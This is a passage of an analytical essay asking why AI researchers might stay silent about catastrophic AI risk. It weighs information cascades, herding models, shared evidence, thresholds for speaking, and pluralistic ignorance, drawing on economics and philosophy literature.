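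Seeing no speakers is such weak evidence because the researcher may be among the first to choose. By the same calculation, someone in a very large group who sees no speakers should think there is a 42% chance that they are the first to choose and a 75% chance that they are among the first three. It would be strange for an AI researcher to believe this about a worry that science fiction had already made popular.

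Cavatorta and colleagues also proved that researchers who see no speakers should follow their own signals, whatever the others are doing. The case for speaking is weakest when every alarmed person speaks, because silence is then the strongest evidence that colleagues aren't alarmed. If some alarmed colleagues are keeping quiet, silence is weaker evidence, and an alarmed researcher has more reason to speak.

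Even without a cascade, the whole field could stay silent. The calculation puts an alarmed researcher in a large group at almost exactly even odds, so one who needs better odds will hesitate. Suppose a public warning is worthwhile only if the probability that the risk is real exceeds 60%, as it was when Ann and Bob could each choose when to speak. If every alarmed researcher spoke, one who saw no speakers would put that probability at 50%, too low to justify a warning. If none spoke, she would still put it at 70%, high enough to speak. In equilibrium, each alarmed researcher who sees no speakers therefore has a small chance of speaking. In a very large field, the chance that nobody ever speaks is then about 13% if the risk is real and 42% if it is not. This is not a cascade, because researchers' choices still depend on their signals, but an outsider could not tell the difference.

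With even odds as the threshold, the theory predicts too much speaking. In a group of 10, a researcher whose own signal is reassuring should speak after seeing four others speak, and in a group of 19 after seeing seven. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that in a large population, a cascade on the visible action is certain to happen eventually, whether or not that action is right. For AI, this would mean that researchers eventually raise the alarm even if there is nothing to fear.

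### When people know how long the silence has lasted

The proof depends on the first researcher and the thousandth seeing the same thing. If researchers knew their place in the order, the thousandth could ignore an alarming signal without the first having to ignore one too, and there would be no contradiction.

In Herrera and Hörner's model, people come across an opportunity at random moments, at an average rate that everyone knows, and each has to decide at once whether to take it. Others see when somebody acts, but not when somebody arrives and declines. As time passes without any action, it becomes more likely that people have had the chance and turned it down, so confidence in the opportunity steadily falls. When somebody acts, confidence jumps back up.

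A version with two possible signals shows how this could silence AI researchers. Suppose one researcher a year, on average, comes to consider catastrophic risk, and each speaks if alarmed. Warnings then arrive at a rate of 0.7 a year if the risk is real and 0.3 a year if it is not, so *t* years of silence multiply the odds that the risk is real by e^(−0.4*t*). After a little over two years of silence, this factor falls to 0.43, enough to cancel one alarming signal. A cascade on silence then begins, in which even alarmed researchers say nothing. If the risk is real, there is a 23% chance that nobody speaks before the cascade begins.

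Herrera and Hörner let signals vary continuously in strength and found that the outcome depends on whether that strength is bounded. If it is unbounded, somebody eventually has evidence strong enough to act on, and if acting is right, people are certain to learn this. If it is bounded, there is some chance that nobody ever acts even though they should. In one of their examples, acting is initially as likely to be right as wrong, and it is worthwhile whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The chance that nobody ever acts when they should is about 14% if the strongest possible signal has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, and 1.4% if the ratio is about 55. A signal near the maximum would always justify acting in this example, so the group never quite enters a cascade, but the longer nobody acts, the fewer people have a strong enough signal.

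Herrera and Hörner compared their model, in which refusals to act are hidden, with the usual one, in which everyone sees each refusal. They found that hiding refusals can make complete inaction more or less likely, depending on how signals are distributed. The longer nobody acts, the stronger a signal people need before they will act, and fewer people have one, whether the state is good or bad. If the rate at which such people arrive falls proportionally faster in the good state than in the bad one, each further period without action becomes less informative, and complete inaction is less likely than when refusals are visible. This is what happens in their example. If the rate falls proportionally faster in the bad state, hiding refusals makes complete inaction more likely.

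Some real-world decisions resemble the version with a clock. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients turn down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue have done so. They also cite field experiments in which employers took a long gap in a job applicant's record as a sign that other employers had rejected the applicant. Nobody has to announce these refusals, because a patient far down the waiting list knows that others have already been offered the kidney, and an employer can see how long an applicant has been out of work.

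AI researchers know roughly how old their field is and how many people work in it, so few could imagine themselves third in line. But Herrera and Hörner stress that people can interpret an absence of action correctly only if they know how often others get the chance to act, and a researcher has little idea how many colleagues have seriously considered catastrophic risk. Suppose our alarmed researcher thinks there is an even chance that nobody else ever has. However long the silence lasts, the researcher's estimate never falls below 65%. After a while it starts to rise again, because a very long silence is better explained by nobody having looked than by everybody having looked and been reassured.

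Even odds may be too generous, though. A researcher who came across the worry by reading or talking to colleagues has reason to suspect that others have too. Herrera and Hörner ask how many scientists have dropped a new idea because they reasonably assumed they weren't the first to think of it. A researcher with a new argument that AI is dangerous might likewise conclude that someone cleverer must already have found a flaw in it.

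### What people do when they see nobody act

Cavatorta and colleagues also tested the theorem in the laboratory, and many participants did not behave as it predicts. The researchers put 195 people, mostly undergraduates at University College London, in groups of 3, 10 or 19. In each round, a computer chose at random whether a "project" was good or bad, and participants predicted which. Each received a private signal, a ball that had a 70% chance of being green if the project was good and a 70% chance of being red if it was bad. The computer also put the participants in a random order and told nobody their place. They learned nothing about the others except how many people ahead of them had predicted a good project.

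In an ordinary experiment, participants could have guessed their position from how long they had been waiting. To prevent this, the researchers had everyone fill in a table before each round, with a prediction for every possible number of earlier "good" predictions and each colour of ball. The computer then assigned the places and the balls and looked up the matching predictions. Since the tables showed what each person would do with either ball, the researchers could see when somebody was ignoring their signal. The groups of 10 and 19 played 15 rounds and the groups of 3 played 30. A correct prediction earned £7 in three rounds picked at random.

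In theory, participants who see no "good" predictions should still take a green ball into account. But in 51% of such cases in the groups of 10, and 54% in the groups of 19, they predicted a bad project whatever the colour of their ball. Cavatorta and colleagues call this down-cascade behaviour. It matches the definition of a cascade on silence in that private evidence made no difference to the choice, although here that choice was a mistake.

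The mistake mattered more than it would have if everyone else had followed the theory. In that case, a participant in a large group with a green ball and no "good" predictions ahead of them would have faced nearly even odds, and tossing a coin would have been almost as good as choosing. But so many participants ignored their green balls that the absence of "good" predictions was weaker evidence than it should have been. The table shows the odds in favour of a good project for someone in this position.

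| Group size | Odds if everyone followed the theory | Odds given how people actually chose | Share who predicted a good project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.76 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.63 | 46% |
| 19 | 1.001 | 1.41 | 41% |

At odds of 1.63, a participant who follows the green ball is right 62% of the time. When the prediction counted for payment, ignoring the ball cost a participant about £1.70 on average in a group of 10 and about £1.20 in a group of 19. The researchers fitted a model in which people make more mistakes when mistakes cost them less. Even with that allowance, participants in the larger groups gave a green ball far too little weight. They chose as if its likelihood ratio were about 1.2 or 1.3, when it was 2.33.

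This surprised the researchers because earlier cascade experiments, in which people saw every choice, had mostly found that participants trusted their own signals too much and followed others too little. Cavatorta and colleagues note that this design makes it hard to detect people following others too much, because following is already justified when one option leads by two choices, and is as reasonable as trusting one's own signal when it leads by one.

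Their interpretation is that participants took the lack of "good" predictions as worse news than it was. More specifically, participants may have been comparing the number of "good" predictions with the size of the whole group, so that none out of 18 looked like a unanimous vote against and eight out of 18 like a close result. That would be a natural mistake, and it would mean they were counting everyone who had not spoken as a no. It would explain why people ignored their green balls more often in larger groups, and also why people in those groups were slow to join a crowd. With a red ball, participants in groups of 19 did not reach an even split until they had seen eight "good" predictions, although the theory predicts that they would all switch at seven and the real odds favoured switching at six.

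The experiment is some evidence for a psychological explanation of the silence about AI over a Bayesian one, in which people weigh evidence as probability theory requires. About half the time, participants ignored an alarming signal because nobody had spoken, which perfect reasoners in this setting would never have done. They did so even with money at stake and feedback after every round. Fear of disapproval does not explain this, since they made their predictions privately at a computer and gained nothing by agreeing with anyone. A cascade on silence could therefore occur in a field where the theorem rules it out, because researchers misjudge what their colleagues' silence means.

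How far this carries over to a research field is uncertain. The participants knew how many people were in their group and that everyone had to make a prediction. In the first row of their table, they had to say what they would do if no one had predicted a good project, which drew their attention to an absence that a working researcher might never notice. Some may also have applied a habit that is useful outside the laboratory, where people usually have some idea how late they are and a long wait with no takers really is bad news. The experiment recorded choices, not beliefs, so it can't show whether people who ignored a green ball had stopped believing it or had only decided not to bet on it. A confidential survey of researchers who behaved the same way would find little worry in the first case but might find a good deal in the second.

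### Refusals and denials that others can see

Sometimes researchers can tell that a colleague has chosen not to speak. If an open letter goes to everyone in a department and the signatures are public, colleagues know that anyone who didn't sign could have. A researcher who declines to answer an interviewer's direct question has also made a visible choice. In a small community where people know who received which invitation, the binary model's assumption could be nearly true.

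For most readers, though, an open letter is another case in which only one action is visible. Cavatorta and colleagues give petitions as an example, since people usually know only how many have signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Readers can count the signatures, but they can't tell how many employees saw the statement and decided not to sign. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, explained his signature by saying that the statement "helps establish common knowledge", which means that everyone knows a thing and knows that everyone else knows it. The signatures can make only the signers' views common knowledge.

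Even a visible refusal to sign may reveal little about the risk, because the statement asked for a particular government policy as well as warning of danger. An employee could share the worry and still refuse because they distrusted the government, disliked the wording or thought the request too weak. Colleagues who assumed from the refusal that the employee was unworried would be making much the same mistake as those who assumed it from a researcher's silence.

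Public denials are much easier to interpret than silence, and they suggest a version of the cascade explanation in which nobody has to notice silence. Suppose Ann dismisses the risk in an interview and Bob, who has not heard her, dismisses it in an essay. Each has revealed a reassuring signal, and together these have a likelihood ratio of 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.18. If Carol has heard both and her own signal is alarming, her estimate is 30%, compared with 43% after two silences. She will not issue a warning whatever her signal is, and neither will anyone else who has heard only Ann and Bob.

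Most of the field could then be silent because of what a few people had said. The two quiet members of the conference panel, too, had just heard their colleagues agree that AGI was far away, and they could learn from that agreement far more easily than from anyone's silence. This version requires early, well-known dismissals from people other researchers trusted. Those researchers must also have heard few equally credible warnings, since one warning from someone as well informed as Ann or Bob would bring Carol back to even odds.

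## Evidence about AI risk is not a single yes-or-no signal

So far, Carol's own evidence has been a single private signal, alarming or reassuring, that is right 70% of the time. A real researcher has read papers, run experiments, argued with colleagues and formed hunches. Some of this evidence may be far stronger than Carol's signal, most of it is available to everyone, and competent people draw opposite conclusions from it.

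### How strong one person's evidence can be

Two silences are enough to silence everyone after them only because no signal is stronger than Carol's. Signals could instead fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with each signal equal to the probability of serious risk that a researcher who knows nothing else should infer from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which the density of signals at *s* is 2*s* if the risk is serious and 2 − 2*s* if it is not. A signal of 0.5 gives no information, but there is always a small chance of a signal as high as 0.99 or 0.999. These signals are unbounded because they can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

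If the odds start out even, Ann speaks when her signal is above 0.5. Her silence makes the odds 3 to 1 against the risk, so Bob needs a signal above 0.75 to speak. If he is silent too, the odds become 5 to 1 against. After ten silences they are 21 to 1 against, and the next researcher needs a signal above 0.95. A strong enough signal would always make the next researcher speak, so nobody is ever in a cascade. If the risk is real, about 9% of researchers have a signal strong enough to speak after ten silences, and the chance that the first ten all stay silent is about 3%. For the first hundred, that chance is 0.3%, and it approaches zero as the number of researchers grows.

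In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) proved the general result that everyone from some point on makes the right choice if signals are unbounded, but a group can settle on the wrong one forever if they are bounded.

Bikhchandani and colleagues also give a bounded version of the example, in which no signal alone justifies a probability below 25% or above 75%. As more researchers stay silent, the odds approach but never reach 3 to 1 against the risk. As in Herrera and Hörner's bounded example, fewer and fewer researchers have a signal strong enough to make them speak. If the risk is real, the field has a 25% chance of ending up permanently silent, almost the same as the 24.7% in the binary model.

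Strictly speaking, this is not a cascade either. In *Observational Learning* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, Smith and Sørensen argue that most familiar continuous distributions behave this way and that true cascades are the exception. The common outcome is a herd, in which everyone eventually acts alike, although a strong enough signal could still have changed somebody's choice. An outsider watching a silent field could not tell a herd from a cascade. So if evidence comes in degrees, the four-premise argument is wrong about the mechanism, but it may still be right that researchers would stay silent.

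It is unclear whether any one person's evidence about AI risk could be strong enough to break any silence. The evidence would have to be something a researcher would almost never see if AI posed no danger. A private demonstration that a system had evaded its developers' control might come close, but only if it also showed what much more capable systems would do.

Strong opinions about AI risk are more common than strong signals. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligent AI under permanent control to building a perpetual motion machine, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought that gradual development and countermeasures would keep the risks manageable. Yampolskiy's conclusion is alarming, but he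 reached it from premises that LeCun could also examine. An argument that convinces one expert but not another is weaker evidence than a signal with 0.99 accuracy.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the strength of signals can be unbounded in one direction and bounded in the other. This may be true of AI, since a demonstration could perhaps come close to proving danger, while no test of today's systems could come as close to proving that future ones will be safe. If so, researchers would always end a mistaken silence eventually, but they could still settle on a false alarm.

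No data could settle whether signals are bounded, because a sample without extremely strong signals might mean only that they are rare. Their rarity is what matters in practice. In *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) calculated how fast evidence accumulates when signals follow a bell curve, and so are unbounded but seldom strong. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth would grow in proportion to the number of people, *t*, if researchers could see one another's signals, but it grows in proportion to √(log *t*) if they see only choices. For signals that point the right way 70% of the time, a million choices provide roughly as much evidence as ten shared signals.

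Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also proved that, for bell-curve signals, the group is certain to stop making wrong choices eventually, but the expected time until the last one is infinite. This is because the probability of mistakes lasting a long time falls too slowly as that time grows. The expected time is finite when strong signals are common enough. Similarly, in the first example above, if the risk is real, somebody is certain to break the opening silence, but the expected number of researchers who stay silent first is infinite. With unbounded signals, researchers are therefore certain to speak up eventually, but not necessarily within anyone's career.

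The guarantee also relies on researchers giving great weight to a lone dissenter. After a hundred silences in that example, the odds are 201 to 1 against the risk, and a single warning moves them to about 2 to 1 in favour, because everyone can work out how strong the speaker's evidence must be. Smith and Sørensen doubt that one person could overturn a herd of a million. They consider a version in which some people choose without regard to the evidence. If one researcher in ten would always speak and one in ten never would, a warning given at odds of 201 to 1 against would move them only to about 186 to 1. Researchers who suspect that dissenters are cranks can therefore hear many warnings before they change their minds.

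### Evidence that everyone has read

Much of the evidence about AI risk was published, so it was never private. If Carol and her colleagues have read the same reassuring paper and she has already taken it into account, their silence gives her evidence only about whatever else they know.

Shared evidence can also keep a whole field silent without any copying. Suppose researchers start at even odds and then all read a reassuring result that is right 75% of the time. A researcher with an alarming private signal of the usual strength then puts the probability of risk at 44%, and one with a reassuring signal puts it at 12.5%. Nobody speaks, including the first researcher, and the outcome would be the same if they couldn't see each other's choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues use a similar case to show that publishing good evidence can leave a group worse informed, because people's choices no longer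 reveal anything about their private signals. The silence is wrong in 25% of cases, about as often as a cascade, but researchers are responding to the literature rather than to their colleagues' behaviour.

All this assumes that people recognise shared evidence. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) think this is unrealistic, because once people imitate one another, most of what a crowd does adds no new evidence. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, modelled people who forget that their predecessors were also learning from others, and so count every choice as a separate judgement.

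The mistake matters even when people announce exact probabilities. Suppose only Ann has evidence, a single reassuring signal, and the others start from even odds and simply combine the probabilities they have heard.

| Speaker | Probability if they allow for copying | Probability if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 30% |
| Bob | 30% | 30% |
| Carol | 30% | 16% |
| Dan | 30% | 3% |
| Eve | 30% | 0.1% |

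Carol treats Bob's 30% as a second opinion, although he was only repeating Ann's. Dan then counts Ann's signal four times, and Eve, the fifth speaker, counts it eight times. Eve ends up nearly certain that there is no danger, based on one moderately reassuring signal.

Eyster and Rabin simulated a line of such people, in which each person received a new signal from the unbounded example and announced an exact probability. About 11% of the time, the group became certain of the wrong answer. Careful reasoners in the same position always learn the truth eventually, and if they start from even odds, they have at most about a 1% chance of becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer along the way. Eyster and Rabin also found that people who neglect copying can stay wrong forever even if they keep receiving new evidence of their own. The same kind of evidence would eventually correct the careful groups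 that Harel and colleagues studied.

This is the best reply to the objection that shared evidence weakens a cascade. Shared evidence does so only if researchers notice that it is shared, and those who don't will herd more than the standard model predicts. But researchers who counted each silence as a separate judgement, as Eve does, would be far too confident to fit the survey answers that Bensinger cited. A milder form of neglect fits better. A researcher who counted the same evidence twice, as Carol does, would still put the risk at 16%.

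### The same evidence, read differently

Carol can work out Ann's signal from Ann's silence only because she knows how Ann would have responded to each possible signal. This requires them to start with the same prior (the probability a person assigns before seeing the evidence), agree on how much each piece of evidence counts, and have the same outcome in mind.

Experts on AI risk appear to start with very different estimates of it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. Moving someone from 0.12% to 20% would take more than six alarming signals of Carol's strength, with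 no reassuring ones. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion brought the two sides little closer together.

People like those in the binary model should not go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that if rational people share a prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Experts who still disagree after months of discussion must therefore differ in their priors, fall short of perfect rationality, or doubt one another's honesty or judgement. In each case, a colleague's silence is harder to interpret. For example, if half the field started out so sceptical that no single signal could make them speak, Carol would need to see four silences, rather than two, before ignoring an alarming signal.

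Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair, and found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The podcast guests who drew these conclusions seldom disagreed about present facts, and differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agreed on the current state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how fast AI's capabilities would grow and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a sample of AI researchers, and what they say on air may not reflect how they formed their views. Still, if disagreements of this kind are common in the field, a silent colleague may have seen the same evidence as Carol but have a different theory of what it means. Carol can learn something from an able colleague's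 rejection of her theory, but much less than she would from a reassuring result she had missed.

People can also appear to disagree when they are answering different questions. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. Such a sceptic might say nothing about AI risk because they take the term to mean risk in the next few decades. A colleague thinking of the whole future would be wrong to infer that they saw no danger.

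Differences in what researchers want can also make it harder to infer their beliefs from whether they speak out. Smith and Sørensen found that when people with the same beliefs would make opposite choices, a group can reach a point where nobody learns more by watching the others, and both choices continue forever. Suppose some researchers become more outspoken as their alarm grows, while others become quieter because they fear that public warnings would set off a race to build the technology. With the right mix, the same share of researchers would speak out whether or not the risk was real, so nobody could learn about the risk from how many did. Some researchers would still be speaking out, however, so this would not explain silence across the whole field.

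In many everyday cases, people eventually learn from experience who was right. Diners who follow a crowd into a bad restaurant taste the food and can warn others. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that seeing the results of other people's choices can break a wrong cascade, but that a group can also settle on a good enough option and never try a better one. Researchers who say nothing about AI risk see only that no catastrophe has happened yet. If the danger lies in systems that nobody has built, they would see this whether or not their silence was wise, and they would never find out what a warning could have achieved.

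### Stating a probability

Researchers who state probabilities can pass on all their evidence. If Ann says 30% and Bob, who has an alarming signal, says 50%, Carol can work out both of their signals. If her own signal is alarming, she says 70%, and the next person can work out all three. In 1993 the economist In Ho Lee showed that rational people learn the truth when they can choose from a continuous range, such as probabilities.

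Adding a few more options doesn't always help, though. Bikhchandani and colleagues work through an example in which people pick a number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from the truth. The truth is 1 if the risk is serious and 0 if it is not. If 0 and 1 are the only options and signals are right 70% of the time, Ann follows her signal and expects to lose 0.30. If she can also answer ½, she does so whichever signal she has, because she then expects to lose only 0.25. Everyone after her does the same. With five evenly spaced options, she would choose 0.25 or 0.75 and reveal her signal again. But if signals are right only 51% of the time, everyone answers at or near the middle even with 49 options.

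For AI, the middle answer might be that nobody can know yet. If evidence about the risk is weak, every researcher could sincerely say this without showing colleagues which way they leaned. This would be a cascade on a noncommittal answer, and an outsider might well count it as part of the silence.

A defender of the cascade explanation can also reply that public speech about AI is often cruder than the theory allows. People sign a letter or don't, and journalists describe them as worried or not. Mossel and Tamuz stress that models that differ only in how much an action reveals can have very different outcomes. A trader's bid, for example, may reveal exactly what they think an asset is worth, or only whether they think it overpriced. Even a stated number can be hard to use if the speaker doesn't say what it refers to. In the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues analysed, about three-quarters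 of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise, and speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated.

A more basic difficulty is that only people who speak can state a probability. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that continuous scales often have an end point. For example, the amount someone drinks at dinner can't go below zero. Silence is the end point here, because researchers stay silent at any probability below their threshold for speaking. Stated probabilities can therefore prevent a cascade among people who already discuss the risk, but do little to stop one among people who have never raised it.

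### How the stakes change the threshold

The probability of danger that justifies speaking need not be 50%, and it could be much lower if the possible harm is human extinction. In the model by Herrera and Hörner, acting is worthwhile when the probability of being right is at least the loss from a wrong action divided by the difference in payoff between a right action and a wrong one. If a false alarm is 1 unit worse than silence and a justified warning is 19 units better, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

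Suppose researchers apply this threshold and start with an estimate of 50%. A reassuring signal that is right 70% of the time lowers Ann's estimate to 30%, still six times the threshold. She speaks whatever her signal is, so Bob learns nothing about it from hearing her. He and everyone after him are in the same position, so they speak too. Bringing anyone below 5% would take four reassuring signals and no alarming ones. Nobody can infer that many from people who speak regardless of their signals, so a cascade of silence cannot start.

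A cascade on silence can form if researchers start at 5%, because they are then exactly at the threshold, as in the original example. A reassuring signal lowers Ann's estimate to 2.2% and an alarming one raises it to 10.9%, so she follows her signal. After two silences, even an alarming signal brings Carol's estimate to only 3.9%, so she and everyone after her say nothing. If the risk is real, the chance of a cascade on silence is again 24.7%.

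| Starting belief | After a reassuring signal | After an alarming signal | Result with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 70% | everyone speaks |
| 5% | 2.2% | 10.9% | a cascade on speaking or on silence |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | everyone is silent without copying |

With signals of this strength, what others do can matter only if researchers start with a probability between about 2.2% and 10.9%. Researchers who start above that range speak even after a reassuring signal, and those who start below it stay silent even after an alarming one. Near the bottom of the range, one silence is enough to start a cascade. If researchers start at 3%, for instance, Ann's silence cancels out Bob's alarming signal and leaves him at 3%, below the threshold for speaking.

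Neither group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study falls inside the range. With a 5% threshold for speaking, a person who starts at the concerned group's 20% would still speak after a reassuring signal, which would lower their estimate to about 10%. A person who starts at the sceptics' 0.12% would stay silent even after an alarming signal, which would raise their estimate to only 0.28%. If researchers held views like these and applied that threshold, a cascade could silence only people whose starting estimates were somewhere between those of the two groups.

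However, the threshold may be higher than 5% even for someone who cares only about the public good. One more warning from a little-known researcher might achieve little, and a false alarm could make people less willing to listen to the next warning. If the benefit of a justified warning were only four times the harm of a false alarm, the threshold would be 20%, and the range would run from about 10% to 37%. The concerned group would then fall within that range, and two early silences could be enough to keep them quiet.

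## Pluralistic ignorance as the explanation

Unlike a cascade, pluralistic ignorance can silence a researcher who already believes that a public warning is justified. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. If most AI researchers were worried but each thought their colleagues were calm, each might keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and their silence would reinforce the false belief that few others were worried.

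### A shared mistake about what others think

Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen (2014), in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, give the example of a teacher who explains difficult material and asks for questions. None of the students has fully understood, but nobody asks anything, because nobody wants to be the only one who is lost. Each student sees that the others aren't asking questions and concludes that the others understood.

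Bjerring and colleagues define pluralistic ignorance by four conditions:

1. Everyone in the group privately holds some view.
2. Everyone believes that all the others hold the opposite view.
3. Everyone acts as if they held the opposite view themselves.
4. Everyone takes the others' actions as strong evidence of what they believe.

Real groups are rarely unanimous, so "most" is a more useful standard than "everyone". The second condition is about second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what other people believe. The last two conditions explain how the group misleads itself. Without them, people could be wrong about each other for more ordinary reasons. Bjerring and colleagues imagine 50 young Danes, all strangers, who think Facebook is a waste of time. Each knows that most Danes of that age use it, and so guesses that the other 49 like it. All 50 are wrong, though none has misled the others.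 AI researchers who believed their field was unworried only because they had read so in a newspaper would be in the same position.

Grosz (2018), in *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, adds that people hide their view because they expect to suffer socially for showing it. Grosz points out that without this addition, the definition could not explain why people keep following customs they dislike.

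The social psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz coined the term "pluralistic ignorance" in 1931. They had found that students did not themselves object to admitting minorities to fraternities and dormitories, but seemed to believe that other students might. Researchers have since reported similar mistakes among prison guards and company directors. When a company is doing badly, its outside directors tend to underestimate how many fellow directors share their doubts about its strategy. Directors resemble AI researchers more than students do, since they are experienced professionals whose job includes raising concerns.

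In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of drinking at Princeton University. Students said they were much less comfortable with drinking than the average student. Merdes (2017), in *Growing Unpopular Norms*, explains that the students' own attitudes were spread fairly evenly across the scale, while their estimates of other students' attitudes clustered around a higher value. Students cannot, on average, be less comfortable than the average student, so either many had misjudged their peers or many had understated their own comfort. A later experiment supports the first interpretation. Christine Schroeder and Prentice taught students about pluralistic ignorance, and those students later drank considerably less, which would be surprising if they had already known what the others thought.

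The Princeton students knew that their peers liked drinking but were wrong about how much. A similar error about the degree of their colleagues' concern could be enough to silence AI researchers. Suppose most of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10% but think their colleagues put it at 2%. Suppose also that anyone who speaks publicly about the risk appears to put it at 5% or more. Each researcher would then expect to stand out by speaking, although most of the field would agree. Only a survey that asks researchers what they think their colleagues believe, as well as what they believe themselves, can show whether they made this mistake.

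### How it differs from a cascade

Dan, the fourth researcher in the queue, is not mistaken about his colleagues. He knows that Carol would have stayed silent whatever her signal was, so he doesn't take her silence as a sign that she is calm. If his own signal is alarming, he thinks there is a 47% chance that hers was too. His silence also matches his own belief, since his estimate of 43% is too low for him to speak.

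In pluralistic ignorance, Dan might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and think 10% was enough to justify a warning, but keep quiet to avoid looking like a crank. He would take Carol's silence to mean that she saw nothing to fear, and she would make the same mistake about him.

| | Cascade on silence | Pluralistic ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief about the risk | too low to justify a warning | high enough to justify one |
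| View of colleagues' silence | mostly copying, so weak evidence of what they think | a sincere sign of calm |
| Reason for silence | it seems to be the right choice | speaking would be embarrassing |
| What a confidential survey would find | beliefs that match the silence | worry that colleagues underestimate |

Pluralistic ignorance doesn't require anyone to choose first. For example, ten researchers might attend a seminar where a speaker presents a disturbing result. All ten are alarmed, and each would say so if they thought it more likely than not that at least three of the other nine were too. Before speaking, each looks at the others while keeping a calm face. Each initially gave any colleague a 50% chance of being alarmed, and assumes that an alarmed colleague would show it four times out of five, so a colleague who looks calm has a one in six chance of being alarmed (0.1/0.6). Each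 researcher therefore expects only one or two of the other nine to be alarmed, when all nine are, and sees an 18% chance that at least three are. As a result, nobody speaks. They all looked at the same time, and if they look again they will see the same calm faces.

They stay silent because each assumes that the others would rarely hide their alarm, even though each has just hidden their own. If they assumed instead that an alarmed colleague would show it only one time in ten, they would put the chance that a calm-looking colleague was alarmed at 47%. They would put the chance that at least three of the nine were alarmed at 88%, so all ten would speak.

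The example also avoids the difficulty that researchers' evidence is complex and mostly public. All ten could have been alarmed by the same paper, whether its evidence was strong or weak. But pluralistic ignorance still requires researchers to infer what their colleagues think from how they behave. If they never notice that nobody is talking about catastrophe, they can't misread the silence. They don't have to count silent colleagues or know who had a chance to speak, because a general impression that the field is relaxed would be enough. Jokes and dismissive remarks could create that impression.

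Some theorists combine pluralistic ignorance with information cascades. Bicchieri and Fukui (1999), in *The Great Illusion*, use both to explain why norms that nearly everyone dislikes, such as bribery where corruption is endemic, can survive. Merdes describes a later model by Cristina Bicchieri in which a few trendsetters act first, according to their own preferences. Everyone else is a conformist, who assumes that the trendsetters' behaviour shows what the majority wants and does the same. Suppose 70% of a field is worried and three people picked at random are the trendsetters. There is a 21.6% chance that at least two of them are unworried and stay silent. If that happens, all the conformists stay silent too, mistakenly believing that most of the field is unworried. Neill's *Cascade Effects in Heterogeneous Populations* reaches a similar result with people who choose one after another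 and use Bayesian reasoning to work out what the majority prefers.

Bicchieri's and Neill's models both describe an informational cascade that ends in pluralistic ignorance. People in these models watch others to find out which choice is popular, whereas in the original model by Bikhchandani and colleagues they do so to find out which choice is right. Researchers in the original model stay silent because the risk seems small, while Bicchieri's conformists stay silent because few others seem worried, even if they are worried themselves.

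Bjerring and colleagues also discuss cascades as a possible cause of pluralistic ignorance, but they note that Miller and Cathy McFarland would object. For Miller and McFarland, pluralistic ignorance arises when people misread others who are behaving the same way they are, not when they generalise from an unrepresentative few. By that standard, researchers who judged the whole field by a few eminent colleagues' dismissals of AI risk would be wrong about the field but not in pluralistic ignorance.

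### Whether reasonable people would make the mistake

Because of the double standard, philosophers disagree about whether rational people could fall into pluralistic ignorance. Bjerring and colleagues think they could. They imagine a party where every new student drinks heavily without enjoying it. Each student sees the others drinking, which suggests the others like it, but also knows from their own case that people sometimes drink without liking it. Bjerring and colleagues argue that what the student sees is usually the stronger evidence, because nothing about the others' behaviour seems insincere.

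Grosz replies that because the students know they are pretending, they have a reason to stop trusting what they see. Suppose a table in a shop looks red, and then a sales clerk tells you that a red light is shining on it. The table may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

People have more reason to doubt one another's sincerity when the consequences of honesty are worse. Grosz imagines a dictator who has put some dissenting advisers to death. An adviser who praises a bad policy out of fear has very good reason to think that the others are doing the same. A confused student has less reason to think that classmates are hiding their own confusion, because they might be willing to risk some embarrassment to learn. Even so, Grosz thinks the student should suspend judgement about whether the classmates understood.

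The pluralistic ignorance explanation for the silence about AI risk has a problem. The more pressure researchers were under to keep quiet, the easier it should have been for each to guess that colleagues were under the same pressure. But if there was little pressure, it is harder to see why so many would have hidden their worry.

One answer is that people aren't fully aware of the impression they give. Prentice and Miller suggested that students may not realise how much keener on drinking they look than they feel. Similarly, a researcher who once mentioned AI safety at the end of a talk might think they had made their concern clear, although the audience barely noticed. *A Logical Model of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2022) argues that the case for calling pluralistic ignorance irrational depends on assumptions about how well people know their own minds. Researchers who don't realise that their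 own behaviour is misleading have no reason to suspect that their colleagues' is too.

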